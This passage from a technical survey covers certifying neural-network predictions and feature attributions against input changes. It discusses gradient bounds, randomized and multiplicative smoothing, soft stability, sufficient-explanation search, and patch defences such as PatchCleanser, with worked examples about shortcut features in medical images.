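All these results require a bound on the size of the masked gradient, not just on how much it changes. The linear model x₁ + 5x₂ discussed earlier has a constant gradient, but its prediction still changes when the masked input does.

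Ghitu and colleagues confuse a limit on the gradient's size with a limit on its change. Their derivation assumes a limit on size, but Proposition 1 refers to "δ-input robustness", which they define as a limit on change. With that definition the proposition is false, because the linear model has δ* = 0 and the proposition would then imply that its output cannot change. Their interval method likewise computes the largest distance between the gradient at x and the gradient elsewhere in the box. They claim that a small enough value protects the prediction, but this doesn't follow because the value is zero for the linear model at every radius.

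The remedy is to add the size of the masked gradient at x to its largest change:

δ* ≤ ‖m⊙∇f(x)‖ + max over x′ in B(x) of ‖m⊙(∇f(x′) − ∇f(x))‖

This correctly gives 5 + 0 = 5 for the linear model and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the two-input network at ε = 2.5. If gradient intervals are available, reading the size directly from them is better. For an entry that equals 2 at x and lies between 0 and 2 throughout the box, the sum gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the interval gives a tighter bound of 2.

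A similar mix-up affects Proposition 2, in which Ghitu and colleagues compare their method with that of Heo and colleagues on a linear model with k masked features. If Heo and colleagues' training keeps the change in output below u, Ghitu and colleagues derive a limit of √k u/ε on the length of the vector of masked weights. For their own method, they derive a limit of u. The two limits are not comparable, because u in the second is a limit on the gradient, not on the change in output.

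The factor √k also comes from a loose step in the proof, which moves one feature at a time. Moving all the masked features at once, each in its worst direction, changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is therefore at most u/ε, and so is the Euclidean length, which can't exceed the sum. With u = 0.4, ε = 0.1 and k = 16, the limit on the length is 4 instead of 16, and it doesn't grow with the number of masked features.

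## Certifying large models with random masks and noise

If interval bounds grow tenfold with every layer, as in the earlier example, they are ten billion times as wide after ten layers. Linear relaxation slows this growth, but classifiers for full-size photographs can have more than a hundred layers. Layer-by-layer methods also need a rule for every type of operation in the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) noted that nobody had yet shown such methods to be feasible on ImageNet.

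Randomised smoothing runs the network on many random variations of the input and returns the class that comes up most often. A small change to the input hardly alters this collection of variations, so it can hardly alter how often each class comes up. This holds whatever happens inside the network, so the method doesn't need to bound anything there.

### Gaussian noise on the masked features

Suppose the mask m is binary and only the masked (non-core) features receive noise. The noisy copies of an input x are x + m⊙η, where each entry of η is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model predicts A, the class the network is most likely to assign to a noisy copy. Let pA be the probability of A and pB the probability of the runner-up, B.

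If the masked features change by ξ, the copies become x + m⊙(ξ + η), so the whole cloud of copies moves by ‖ξ‖ and keeps its shape. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all networks that give A a probability of pA before the move, the one under which A loses the most votes splits the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to ξ. This network assigns a copy to A if the noise in the direction of ξ is below a cut-off, and to B otherwise.

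Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function. The cut-off is then σΦ⁻¹(pA). After the move, the noise has to be lower by ‖ξ‖ for a copy to stay below the cut-off, so A keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖ξ‖/σ).

By the same argument, B's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖ξ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger, which means that ‖ξ‖ must be less than

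R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from σ, pA and pB alone, and for linear models this radius is exact. For example, a model with margin x₁ + 5x₂ predicts class A at x = (1, 0). With x₂ masked and σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays in class A if x₂ > −0.2, which has probability Φ(0.4), or about 0.66. The radius is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the prediction changes when x₂ falls by exactly that amount.

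As with the gradient bound, R covers the box of radius ε around k masked features if ε√k < R. With R = 0.64, each pixel in a 4 × 4 token may change by just under 0.16. Covering the removal of the token from the earlier X-ray requires a radius of 3.4. If pA is still 0.9 and pB 0.1, σ must be about 2.7, which is enough noise to obscure everything in the token. The network couldn't cope with that much noise over the whole image, but here the noise doesn't reach the lungs, so a network that relies on them might still classify 90% of the noisy copies correctly.

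The drawback is that the smoothed model needs the mask for every prediction, whereas interval bounds need it only for the certificate. If a reliable mask is available, blanking out the masked region before each prediction gives a stronger guarantee with a single run of the network, because the network receives the same input whatever the region contained. Masked noise makes more sense if the region may hold useful information, or if the network handles noise better than blank patches. Both blanking and masked noise require the original and changed inputs to have the same mask.

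### Counting votes in a sample

Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a large network, so a program estimates them from a sample. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) describe a typical procedure in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The program uses one batch of noisy copies to select the leading class, then a fresh batch to compute a lower confidence bound on pA and an upper bound on pB. These bounds replace the true values in the formula. If they overlap, the program abstains.

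For example, if 900 of 1,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on pA at a failure probability of 0.1% is about 0.87. If pB is at most 1 − pA, using this bound instead of the observed share of 0.9 reduces the radius for σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to about 0.55.

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If all n copies vote for A, the lower bound on pA is 0.001 to the power 1/n:

| Copies, all voting for A | Lower bound on pA | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
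|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many runs increases the radius only by a factor of about 2.5. If the network's output doesn't depend on the masked region, increasing the radius by raising σ takes much less computation. The two-input network assigns every copy to class A at any noise level, so 100 copies always certify a radius of 1.5σ.

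The 0.1% is the chance that random sampling produces a wrong bound. If the bounds are right, no change within the radius can alter the prediction, even one chosen by an attacker. The risk applies to each image separately, so among 1,000 certified X-rays we should expect up to one with invalid bounds.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. The original network might, for example, switch to another class when a masked pixel's value is between 0.300 and 0.301. Hardly any noisy copies fall in that range, so the vote doesn't change, but a hospital that deploys the original network could still see its prediction switch. The deployed smoothed model also has to vote with a finite sample, so close votes can come out differently on two runs.

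Leaving out some of the copies can invalidate the radius. Khilji and colleagues give an example with one feature and σ = 1, where a program counts only the copies that the network classifies with more than 90% confidence. At −0.1, one class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because moving the input also changes how many copies pass the filter. If the discarded copies stay in the total, the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found actual label changes inside the radii claimed for a publicly released confidence filter.

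The usual formula provably remains valid if a filter accepts a fixed, convex set of inputs (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The valid pixel range is a box, which is convex, so a program may discard copies with masked pixels below 0 or above 1. But for a 4 × 4 token with pixels at 0.95 and σ = 0.5, this would keep only about 2 copies in 100,000. Clipping each pixel to the valid range is also allowed and keeps every copy.

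### Noise over the whole image

If every pixel gets noise, the smoothed model no longer needs a mask, because the guarantee covers every change shorter than R, including changes confined to the masked region. Cohen and colleagues built such classifiers for ImageNet. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the model classified correctly with a certificate at the given radius. The last column converts the radius into the largest change allowed to each of the 48 values in a 4 × 4 colour patch.

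| Radius R | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Change per value in a 4 × 4 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 18 grey levels |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 37 grey levels |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 74 grey levels |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 110 grey levels |

Removing the X-ray token changes its pixels by about 217 grey levels, so none of these radii would be large enough to cover this change. The table also shows that ordinary accuracy falls from 67% to 44% as the noise on the evidence itself rises from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.

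*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing handles larger models and data sets than verifiers do and gives better certified accuracy. It also proposes a way to compute the computationally intensive certificates less often. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linearised model and reports that certification is almost ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, it reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 29.2% for the best sampling method in its comparison. The paper calls its certificates statistically sound, but a linearised network can miss kinks away from x, as the two-input network showed, so their validity depends on how well the method accounts for that error.

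### Certifying each pixel of an attribution map

Voting also works for attribution maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* does this in three steps:

1. Sparsify: the program computes a map and labels the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0.
2. Smooth: it repeats this for many noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel gets each label.
3. Certify: a pixel receives a label if the probability of that label is above a threshold t. Otherwise the program abstains on that pixel.

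All the certified pixels keep their labels within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(t), by the same argument as for two classes. With the paper's usual settings of σ = 0.15 and t = 0.75, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Earlier smoothing methods gave one number for the whole map, such as the guaranteed overlap between the top pixels before and after a change, but didn't identify the stable pixels.

The certificate covers only the smoothed map's labels, so a pixel's exact score may still change. For a mask, the most useful result would be a certified 0 on every masked pixel, because no permitted change could then bring the token into the top K%. A certified 1 on the token would mean that the map consistently highlights the shortcut.

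The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Two methods did not run on the transformer. The tests used 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each, and a failure probability of 0.1%. The researchers increased the noise to compare radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. Most methods had fewer certified pixels at the larger radii.

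Among maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels. It hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by how the output responds. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, came second. The other backpropagation methods, including the plain input gradient, had almost no certified pixels. The input gradient, which interval methods usually bound, is therefore one of the hardest maps to certify by voting, at least with noise on the whole image.

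Gradient maps at the final layer had very high certification rates on the convolutional networks because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether certified pixels were in sensible places, the researchers combined four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured how many of the certified top pixels fell on the image of the target class. The final-layer gradient maps did no better than chance. RISE, LRP and a method that slides a blank square over the image were close to perfect at the input layer when K was 10%.

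RISE's stability requires a lot of computation. Each map uses 6,000 random masks, so 100 noisy copies require 600,000 runs of the network per image. Even 100 copies are too few for a strict threshold such as t = 0.95, at which no method had any certified pixels. A pixel whose true probability is exactly 0.95 would get the same label in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, which exceeds the permitted 0.1%. Certifying one pixel requires at least 135 copies, and certifying all the pixels together requires more.

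At a radius of 0.10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, each value in a 4 × 4 colour patch may change by less than 4 grey levels. The proof would also work if noise were added only to the masked pixels, which would allow much larger radii without disturbing the core. The published tests do not include this case.

### Hiding features at random

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to changes that replace a whole patch. A patch of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours has 2,352 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a Euclidean distance of about 24. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) count changed features instead of measuring distance. In one of their examples, a pneumonia classifier's confidence changes significantly when a single patch of this size is added to the visible part of an X-ray.

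The smoothed model keeps each feature with probability λ, sets the others to zero, and averages the network's class probabilities over these random choices. Suppose two versions of an image differ only in that r features are visible in one and hidden in the other. If the random choice drops all r features, the network receives the same input for both versions. The chance that at least one of the r features is kept is at most rλ, and each class probability lies between 0 and 1, so each average changes by at most rλ. The output is therefore λ-Lipschitz in the number of features shown or hidden.

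The leading class can lose at most rλ and the runner-up can gain at most rλ. If the gap between them is d, the prediction therefore holds for

r ≤ d/(2λ).

With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/4, the limit is 1.2, so showing or hiding any one feature doesn't change the prediction. If the gap stays at 0.6, lowering λ to 1/8 raises the limit to 2.4, which certifies two features. But the gap may well shrink, because the network now receives only an eighth of the image on average. Since the gap can't exceed 1, λ = 1/4 can certify at most two features, λ = 1/8 at most four, and λ above 1/2 none.

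Xue and colleagues apply this either by starting with only the features that an explanation selects and adding others, or by starting with the full image and removing features. (They mark visible features with 1, the reverse of the convention for m.) For our purposes, the explanation would be the core region, and the added features would come from the masked region.

Additive noise fails here because it can reveal features that the mask hides. Suppose a feature has the value 10, and a mask entry of 0 hides it. If noise changes that entry to 0.3, the network receives 3 instead of 0. If we instead set the feature itself to zero before smoothing, the network receives 0 regardless of noise in the mask. The two ways of hiding the feature then give different outputs, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the other. Dropping features at random avoids this problem because it multiplies each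 mask entry by 0 or 1, so an entry of 0 stays 0.

As stated, their theorem covers only showing and hiding the original features, not replacing one hospital's token with another's, but the same argument applies to replacement. If two images differ in r features, whatever the new values are, the network receives identical inputs whenever the random choice drops those r features, so the averages again differ by at most rλ. In the example with a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/4, a token that fits inside one patch could therefore have any contents without changing the prediction.

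The proof does not require features to be kept or masked independently of one another, which allows an exact calculation. One can place the features at random around a circle with 64 positions and keep those in the quarter just ahead of a pointer. As the pointer moves through all 64 positions, each feature is kept exactly 16 times, so λ = 1/4. Running the network on all 64 masked versions of the input gives the exact average, so the certificate is deterministic, with no failure probability.

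Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer and ResNet50 on randomly masked ImageNet images, and the language model RoBERTa on randomly masked tweets. They divided each image into 64 patches and certified 2,000 images. Guarantees for removing patches from the full image covered larger changes than those for adding patches to an explanation, because the network is more confident when more of the image is visible. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, especially for ResNet50.

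An attack search often failed to change the prediction even when allowed to alter up to half of the patches, but the best possible certificate at λ = 1/8 covers changes to only 4 of 64 patches. This gap suggests, but does not prove, that the certificates are conservative.

For such small numbers, exhaustive checking is a practical alternative. If an explanation contains 16 of the 64 patches, there are 1,176 ways to add one or two of the other 48, and running the original network on all of them gives an exact answer without smoothing. Checking every addition of up to four patches takes 213,052 runs, compared with 64 for the smoothed model. Exhaustive checking also can't cover arbitrary new contents.

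### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one so that they can cover larger changes. They define the stability rate as the probability that the prediction stays the same when we add a set of up to r features to an explanation, chosen uniformly at random from all such sets. In one of their images, a network recognises a loggerhead turtle from a few patches, but adding three more changes its prediction to "coral reef". This one failure rules out a worst-case certificate at r = 3, while the stability rate measures how rare such failures are.

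Estimating the rate takes no smoothing and works with any network. To be within e of the true rate, with failure probability δ, it is enough to test

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2e²)

random sets. With e = δ = 0.1 this comes to 150, however large the network or the image. An error of 0.01 would take about 15,000.

Jin and colleagues also say that the method can certify "hard" stability, meaning that no added set changes the prediction, but their theorem proves less. If all 150 tests succeed, we can be 90% confident that at most about 1.5% of the sets change the prediction.

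That remaining 1.5% matters when checking for shortcuts. Suppose an image has 196 patches and the explanation contains 49. One of the other 147 patches shows a hospital token, which changes the prediction whenever it is visible. For r = 1 there are 148 equally likely choices, including adding nothing, so the stability rate is 99.3%. There is about a 36% chance that all 150 tests miss the token, in which case the network would get a perfect score despite depending on the feature we wanted to rule out. Gaussian smoothing also has a failure probability, but a valid certificate from it covers the worst change within the radius.

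Choosing all sets with equal probability also gives more weight to large ones. For r = 3 in this example, 98% of the sets contain exactly three patches, so failures that occur only when a single patch is added barely affect the measured rate. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious version that computes a separate rate for each size and reports the lowest. They also acknowledge that statistical certificates may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

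Soft stability is better suited to comparing explanation methods. On 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets, it gave useful numbers at sizes where multiplicative smoothing could not certify anything. For the image networks, LIME and SHAP, which test the model on altered inputs, gave more stable explanations than gradient-based methods, and all of these methods did better than random selections. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart, and multiplicative smoothing was sometimes competitive for small sets when λ was 1/8.

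The two approaches can also work together. Smoothing that keeps at least half of the features (λ ≥ 0.5) is too mild for worst-case certificates beyond a single feature, but it generally raised the stability rate while preserving most of the accuracy. The improvement was clearest for the ResNets. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so with λ = 0.5 a bound of 0.8 rises to 0.9. The actual rate need not rise by the same amount, because the bound is only a guaranteed minimum.

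### Certificates for a model's internal parts

Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas from input features to a model's internal components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses randomised smoothing to give stability guarantees for circuits, the subsets of neurons, attention heads and connections that researchers select to explain how a model handles a concept.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides deterministic guarantees for attention heads, which distribute a total weight of 1 over the words or image patches in the input. It computes limits on each weight over a bounded set of inputs, then checks whether the same k items always receive the most weight. The fixed total makes this check stronger than comparing the intervals alone. Suppose the weight on item A lies between 0.45 and 0.8, on B between 0.1 and 0.5, and on C between 0.15 and 0.4. The intervals for A and B overlap,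 but B can never receive more weight than A, because A has at least 0.45 and C at least 0.15, which leaves at most 0.4 for B.

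## Certifying a prediction when no mask is supplied

The certificates so far required someone to mark the irrelevant region in advance, which is not always possible. A user may want to find which features can change without altering the prediction, in which case the mask is the result of the search. Or an adversary may place a single patch anywhere in the image, and the user needs a guarantee that holds for every possible location.

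### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction for all permitted values of the other features. We can test a proposed set by setting the mask to 0 for its features and 1 for all others. The set is sufficient exactly when the prediction certificate holds for this mask. The set of all features is always sufficient because nothing can then change, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set.

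Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard greedy search:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, along with any already freed, and ask a verifier whether the prediction still holds.
3. If it does, leave the feature free. If not, fix it again permanently.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

One pass over the features is enough to find a minimal set, meaning that freeing any one feature in it would break the guarantee. This is because if freeing a feature breaks the prediction early in the search, it would also break it later, when other features can change too. The search takes one verifier call per feature, or 784 for a small digit image.

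The order of the features can change the answer. Suppose the margin is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, with x = (1, 1, 1) and ε = 1. The margin at x is 2.5, and a free feature can fall to 0, so freeing x₁ lowers the worst-case margin by 2, while freeing x₂ or x₃ lowers it by 1.

| Order | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.5, stays free | −0.5, fixed again | −0.5, fixed again | {x₂, x₃} |
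| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1.5, stays free | 0.5, stays free | −1.5, fixed again | {x₁} |

Both explanations are minimal, but only {x₁} is the smallest possible. The example also shows that a free feature can still be relevant, since the first order frees x₁ even though it has the largest weight.

The order in which the search frees pixels matters when looking for shortcuts. If it frees the lung pixels of an X-ray first, this may use up the margin, and the hospital token then ends up in the explanation even if the network hardly relies on it. Freeing the token's pixels first is the same test as supplying a mask of the token, because all other pixels stay fixed.

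The explanation also depends on the radius. For the same three features:

| ε | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The empty set |
| 0.8 | {x₁}, {x₂} or {x₃} |
| 1 | {x₁} or {x₂, x₃} |
| 1.5 | {x₁, x₂} or {x₁, x₃} |
| 3 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

An empty explanation at ε = 0.5 means only that no change of that size can alter the prediction, even if all the features change together. A short explanation is therefore hard to interpret without its radius.

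### Minimal and smallest

A greedy search finds a minimal explanation, but not necessarily the smallest one. Checking every set of features would find the smallest, but n features have 2ⁿ sets. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for ReLU networks, finding the smallest explanation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. It requires searching for a set such that every permitted change to the other features preserves the prediction, and even checking one proposed set is a full verification problem.

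Guaranteeing an explanation whose size is within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest is provably as hard, in the worst case, as finding the smallest one. For a digit image, √n is 28.

In practice, programs rely on a good order for freeing features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) computes a lower bound on the margin when each feature varies alone, and frees the features with the highest bounds first. In the example above, this order starts with x₂ and x₃ and finds the smallest explanation. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, it gave explanations of 287 features on average, compared with 852 for the order used by an earlier method, VeriX. VeriX's successor, VeriX+, had already achieved 290, so most of the improvement came before this paper.

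### Making the search faster

Each verifier call can take a long time, and the greedy search needs hundreds of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the time per call by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original.

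If the check fails, the program takes the counterexample and runs it through the original network. A real counterexample means that the feature must stay fixed. A false one means that the merging was too coarse, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The final explanation is the same as the ordinary greedy search would give, but it usually arrives sooner. The sizes below are averages when the search stops at a time limit:

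| Data set | Full search, original network | Full search, merged neurons | Time limit | Size, original network | Size, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that assess sufficiency from sampled inputs. At most 25% of the explanations from these methods were sufficient on any of the three data sets, and none of those from SIS were sufficient on CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but SIS took 323 seconds per image on MNIST, longer than the search with a proof.

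FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma and colleagues, saves verifier calls by trying to free many features at once. If the verifier can't prove that a batch is safe, FaVeX halves it. Once a single feature fails, FaVeX tests the rest one at a time, because further large batches are unlikely to succeed. It also reuses the input that came closest to changing the previous prediction, keeping that input's values for the features that were already free and searching only over the new one.

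On the traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, the average time fell to 30 seconds, from 688 seconds for a one-by-one search and 477 seconds for an earlier binary search. Much of the speedup came from the narrower search for counterexamples.

On larger networks, the verifier often times out. A standard search then fixes the feature as a precaution, so the result is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. On a digit network with 230,000 ReLUs and ε = 0.25, this search took about four hours per image and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels. It found no counterexamples, so all 452 pixels were fixed because of timeouts.

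De Palma and colleagues instead put such features in an "unknown" group and let them keep varying while the search tests the others. This permits more changes, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The time fell to about 74 minutes, and the search found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 unknown. These are averages over only three images.

The proof in this case covers changes to the remaining 327 or so pixels, with both groups held fixed. A counterexample for a pixel may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel has to be in the explanation. In the paper's nine-feature example, the standard search safely frees x₈, but the new search finds a counterexample for it because the unknown feature x₇ is also varying.

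Consecutive verifier calls are often similar, so some work could be reused between them. The learned conflicts described earlier remain valid only for a smaller set of permitted changes, but each successful step enlarges the set by freeing one more feature. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse conflicts only after a failed check or a timeout, when the search tries freeing fewer features.

The benefit for explanations was small. The 1.9-fold speed-up came from a different task, in which the verifier splits a region of inputs into smaller ones. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced conflicts that the search could reuse. For those images, the average size of the explanation found within the time limit fell from 849 features to 844, when the free features could take any value in their domain.

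FaVeX reuses the cases into which the previous call divided the problem and computes new bounds for each. This is valid even when the set grows, because the cases still cover every possibility. Reusing the cases made the search more than 1.7 times as fast on two of the small networks but didn't help on the larger ones.

### Models with easily found smallest explanations

In an additive model, the score is a constant plus one term per feature:

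f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each term fᵢ can be a small neural network with a single input. If freeing feature i can lower its term by at most Δᵢ, then freeing several features can lower the score by at most the sum of their Δᵢ, and some permitted input lowers it by exactly that sum. The smallest explanation is therefore found by freeing features in increasing order of Δᵢ until freeing the next one would let the prediction change. This order works because exchanging a freed feature for a fixed one with a smaller Δᵢ keeps the explanation valid and the same size.

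*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) computes a range for each Δᵢ and narrows the ranges until they no longer overlap, which is enough to sort the features without exact values. A binary search then finds how many features can be free. With 1,000 features, this takes about 10 checks of the full model instead of 1,000. Sorting also requires verifier calls, but each involves only one small network, and they can run in parallel. If two features have almost equal Δᵢ, separating them can take many more calls.

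The greedy search in this comparison used an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature:

| Data set | Smallest explanation | Time | Greedy explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features | 36 s | 16.3 features | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features | 133 s | 3.8 features | 408 s |
| HELOC home loans | 5.6 features | 318 s | 9.5 features | 250 s |

The new method was slower on HELOC, but it solved the harder problem. Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to about 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could then confirm only 31% of the explanations on Credit and 25% on HELOC. The samples missed inputs where a term dips, even though each term depends on a single number.

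Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a symptom that matters only above a certain age. Refaeli and colleagues add terms that depend on several features, and prove that finding the smallest explanation can then be as hard as it is for general networks, even if each term uses at most a small fixed number of features. The problem becomes easier again if the features fall into small groups and interact only within them, because the program can treat each group as a unit.

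They tested models of this kind on nine tabular data sets, with terms of up to two features. On all nine, the explanations were smaller on average than those from either greedy search. On HELOC, they used 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy searches. The paper says the new method was slower only on California Housing, but its results also show the method taking 69 seconds on Diabetes, compared with 59 for one of the greedy searches.

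For models without such groups, they use the stricter test mentioned earlier, which gives each term its own copy of a shared feature. This method was the fastest on eight of the nine data sets, taking 63 seconds on Adult compared with over 2,000 for the greedy searches. It produced the smallest explanations on only four data sets, because the test rejects some sufficient sets.

### Training a network to give short explanations

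A network can also learn to output its own explanation. In sufficient subset training, which Bassan and colleagues introduce alongside their hardness results, the network produces class scores and also a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The program then changes the other features and runs the network again. The training loss has three parts: the classification loss, a penalty if the second run doesn't give the same class, and a penalty on the sum of the feature scores, which keeps the explanation short.

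There are three versions, which differ in how they change the other features:

| Version | Change to the other features | What would prove sufficiency for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Replaces them with fixed values, such as zero | One run of the network, for that replacement only |
| Probabilistic | Draws random values | Enough samples give a statistical bound on how often the prediction changes |
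| Robust | Uses projected gradient descent to look for the most harmful change within ε | A separate verifier call |

None of the versions gives a proof that holds for every permitted change. The robust version has the closest aim, but a failed attack does not rule out a harmful change. A user could check the explanation with one verifier call instead of hundreds. If that call fails, the user can still run the greedy search.

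With the robust version and ε = 0.12, the explanations contained 1.4% of the input on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet. They withstood the attack for 99.3%, 90.4% and 80.9% of test images, respectively, so at least about 19% of the ImageNet explanations are insufficient. Producing an explanation took a fraction of a millisecond, compared with minutes for the other methods on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST and fell by 2% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

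Anchors explanations withstood the same kind of attack on 97.5% of MNIST images, but a verifier had confirmed only 25% of them in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The two tests used different networks, so the gap is not entirely due to the difference between attack and proof. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the percentage of explanations that withstand an attack as a certified percentage.

The explanations on MNIST are also surprisingly short. The robust version fixes about 11 pixels. The probabilistic version fixes only about 5, too few to show a person the shape of a digit, and gives all the others random values. The robust explanations are probably short because ε = 0.12 is too small to change most digits, whichever pixels are fixed. In the probabilistic version, pure black or white pixels stand out among random greys, so the network may have learned to use their positions to identify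 the class it predicted for the original image. Such an explanation would be sufficient by definition but would reveal little about the evidence in that image.

### One patch in an unknown place

Suppose an adversary can change every pixel in any one 32 × 32 square of a 224 × 224 image, or about 2% of the image. The square has 193 possible positions along each axis, or 37,249 in total. A verifier could treat each position as a separate mask, but its bounds would be far too loose for a large network.

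PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) needs no bounds. It blanks out parts of the image with a set of square masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. A mask 64 pixels wide covers a 32-pixel patch at 33 positions along each axis, so six mask positions per axis are enough, or 36 masks in total.

The defence works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image with each mask in turn. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
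2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second. If all the new answers match the first mask's answer, return that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from step 1.

If the network predicts the same class c for the original image under every pair of masks, the defence returns c after any permitted patch attack. The pairs include each mask paired with itself, so the check takes 666 runs of the network.

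To see why, let A be a mask that covers the patch. With A applied, the attacked and original images are identical, so the network predicts c under A and under A combined with any other mask. If all the predictions in step 1 agree, they must match the prediction under A, which is c.

If the answers don't agree, any mask B that gives a wrong answer fails the test in step 2, because adding A to B hides the patch and changes the answer to c. If c is the most common answer, the defence returns it in step 3. Otherwise, A is one of the masks tested in step 2, and it passes because adding any second mask to A also gives c.

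The proof's only assumption about the network is that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The proof also applies when the received image already contains a patch, as it may in deployment. If all 666 runs on the received image give c, the defence would also have returned c for the clean original, because the two images differ by only one permitted patch.

Double masking covers a case that supplied masks handle badly, a coloured patch that appears beside a skin cancer, because it tests all positions, including skin that is currently bare. But it covers only patches up to the chosen size, and two masks together can hide 16% of the image. If a lesion is small enough to disappear behind them, the network has no basis for the correct answer, so certification will usually fail. Allowing two separate patches would require treating every pair of the 36 masks as one mask, which would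 raise the number of runs from 666 to about 222,000.

### Showing only a small part of the image

An older approach does the reverse. It shows the network one small block or band of the image at a time and takes a vote. This is a form of the random hiding described in the previous section, but the program tries every position. A 32 × 32 image has 32 vertical bands 4 pixels wide, if bands may wrap around the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. Each vote that switches from the leading class to a rival reduces the lead by 2, so the prediction holds if the lead is more than 16 votes.

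With 4 × 4 blocks, the same patch touches only 64 of the 1,024 positions, or 6% of the votes instead of 25%. The drawback is that each vote depends on just 16 pixels, whereas in PatchCleanser the network always receives at least 84% of the image.

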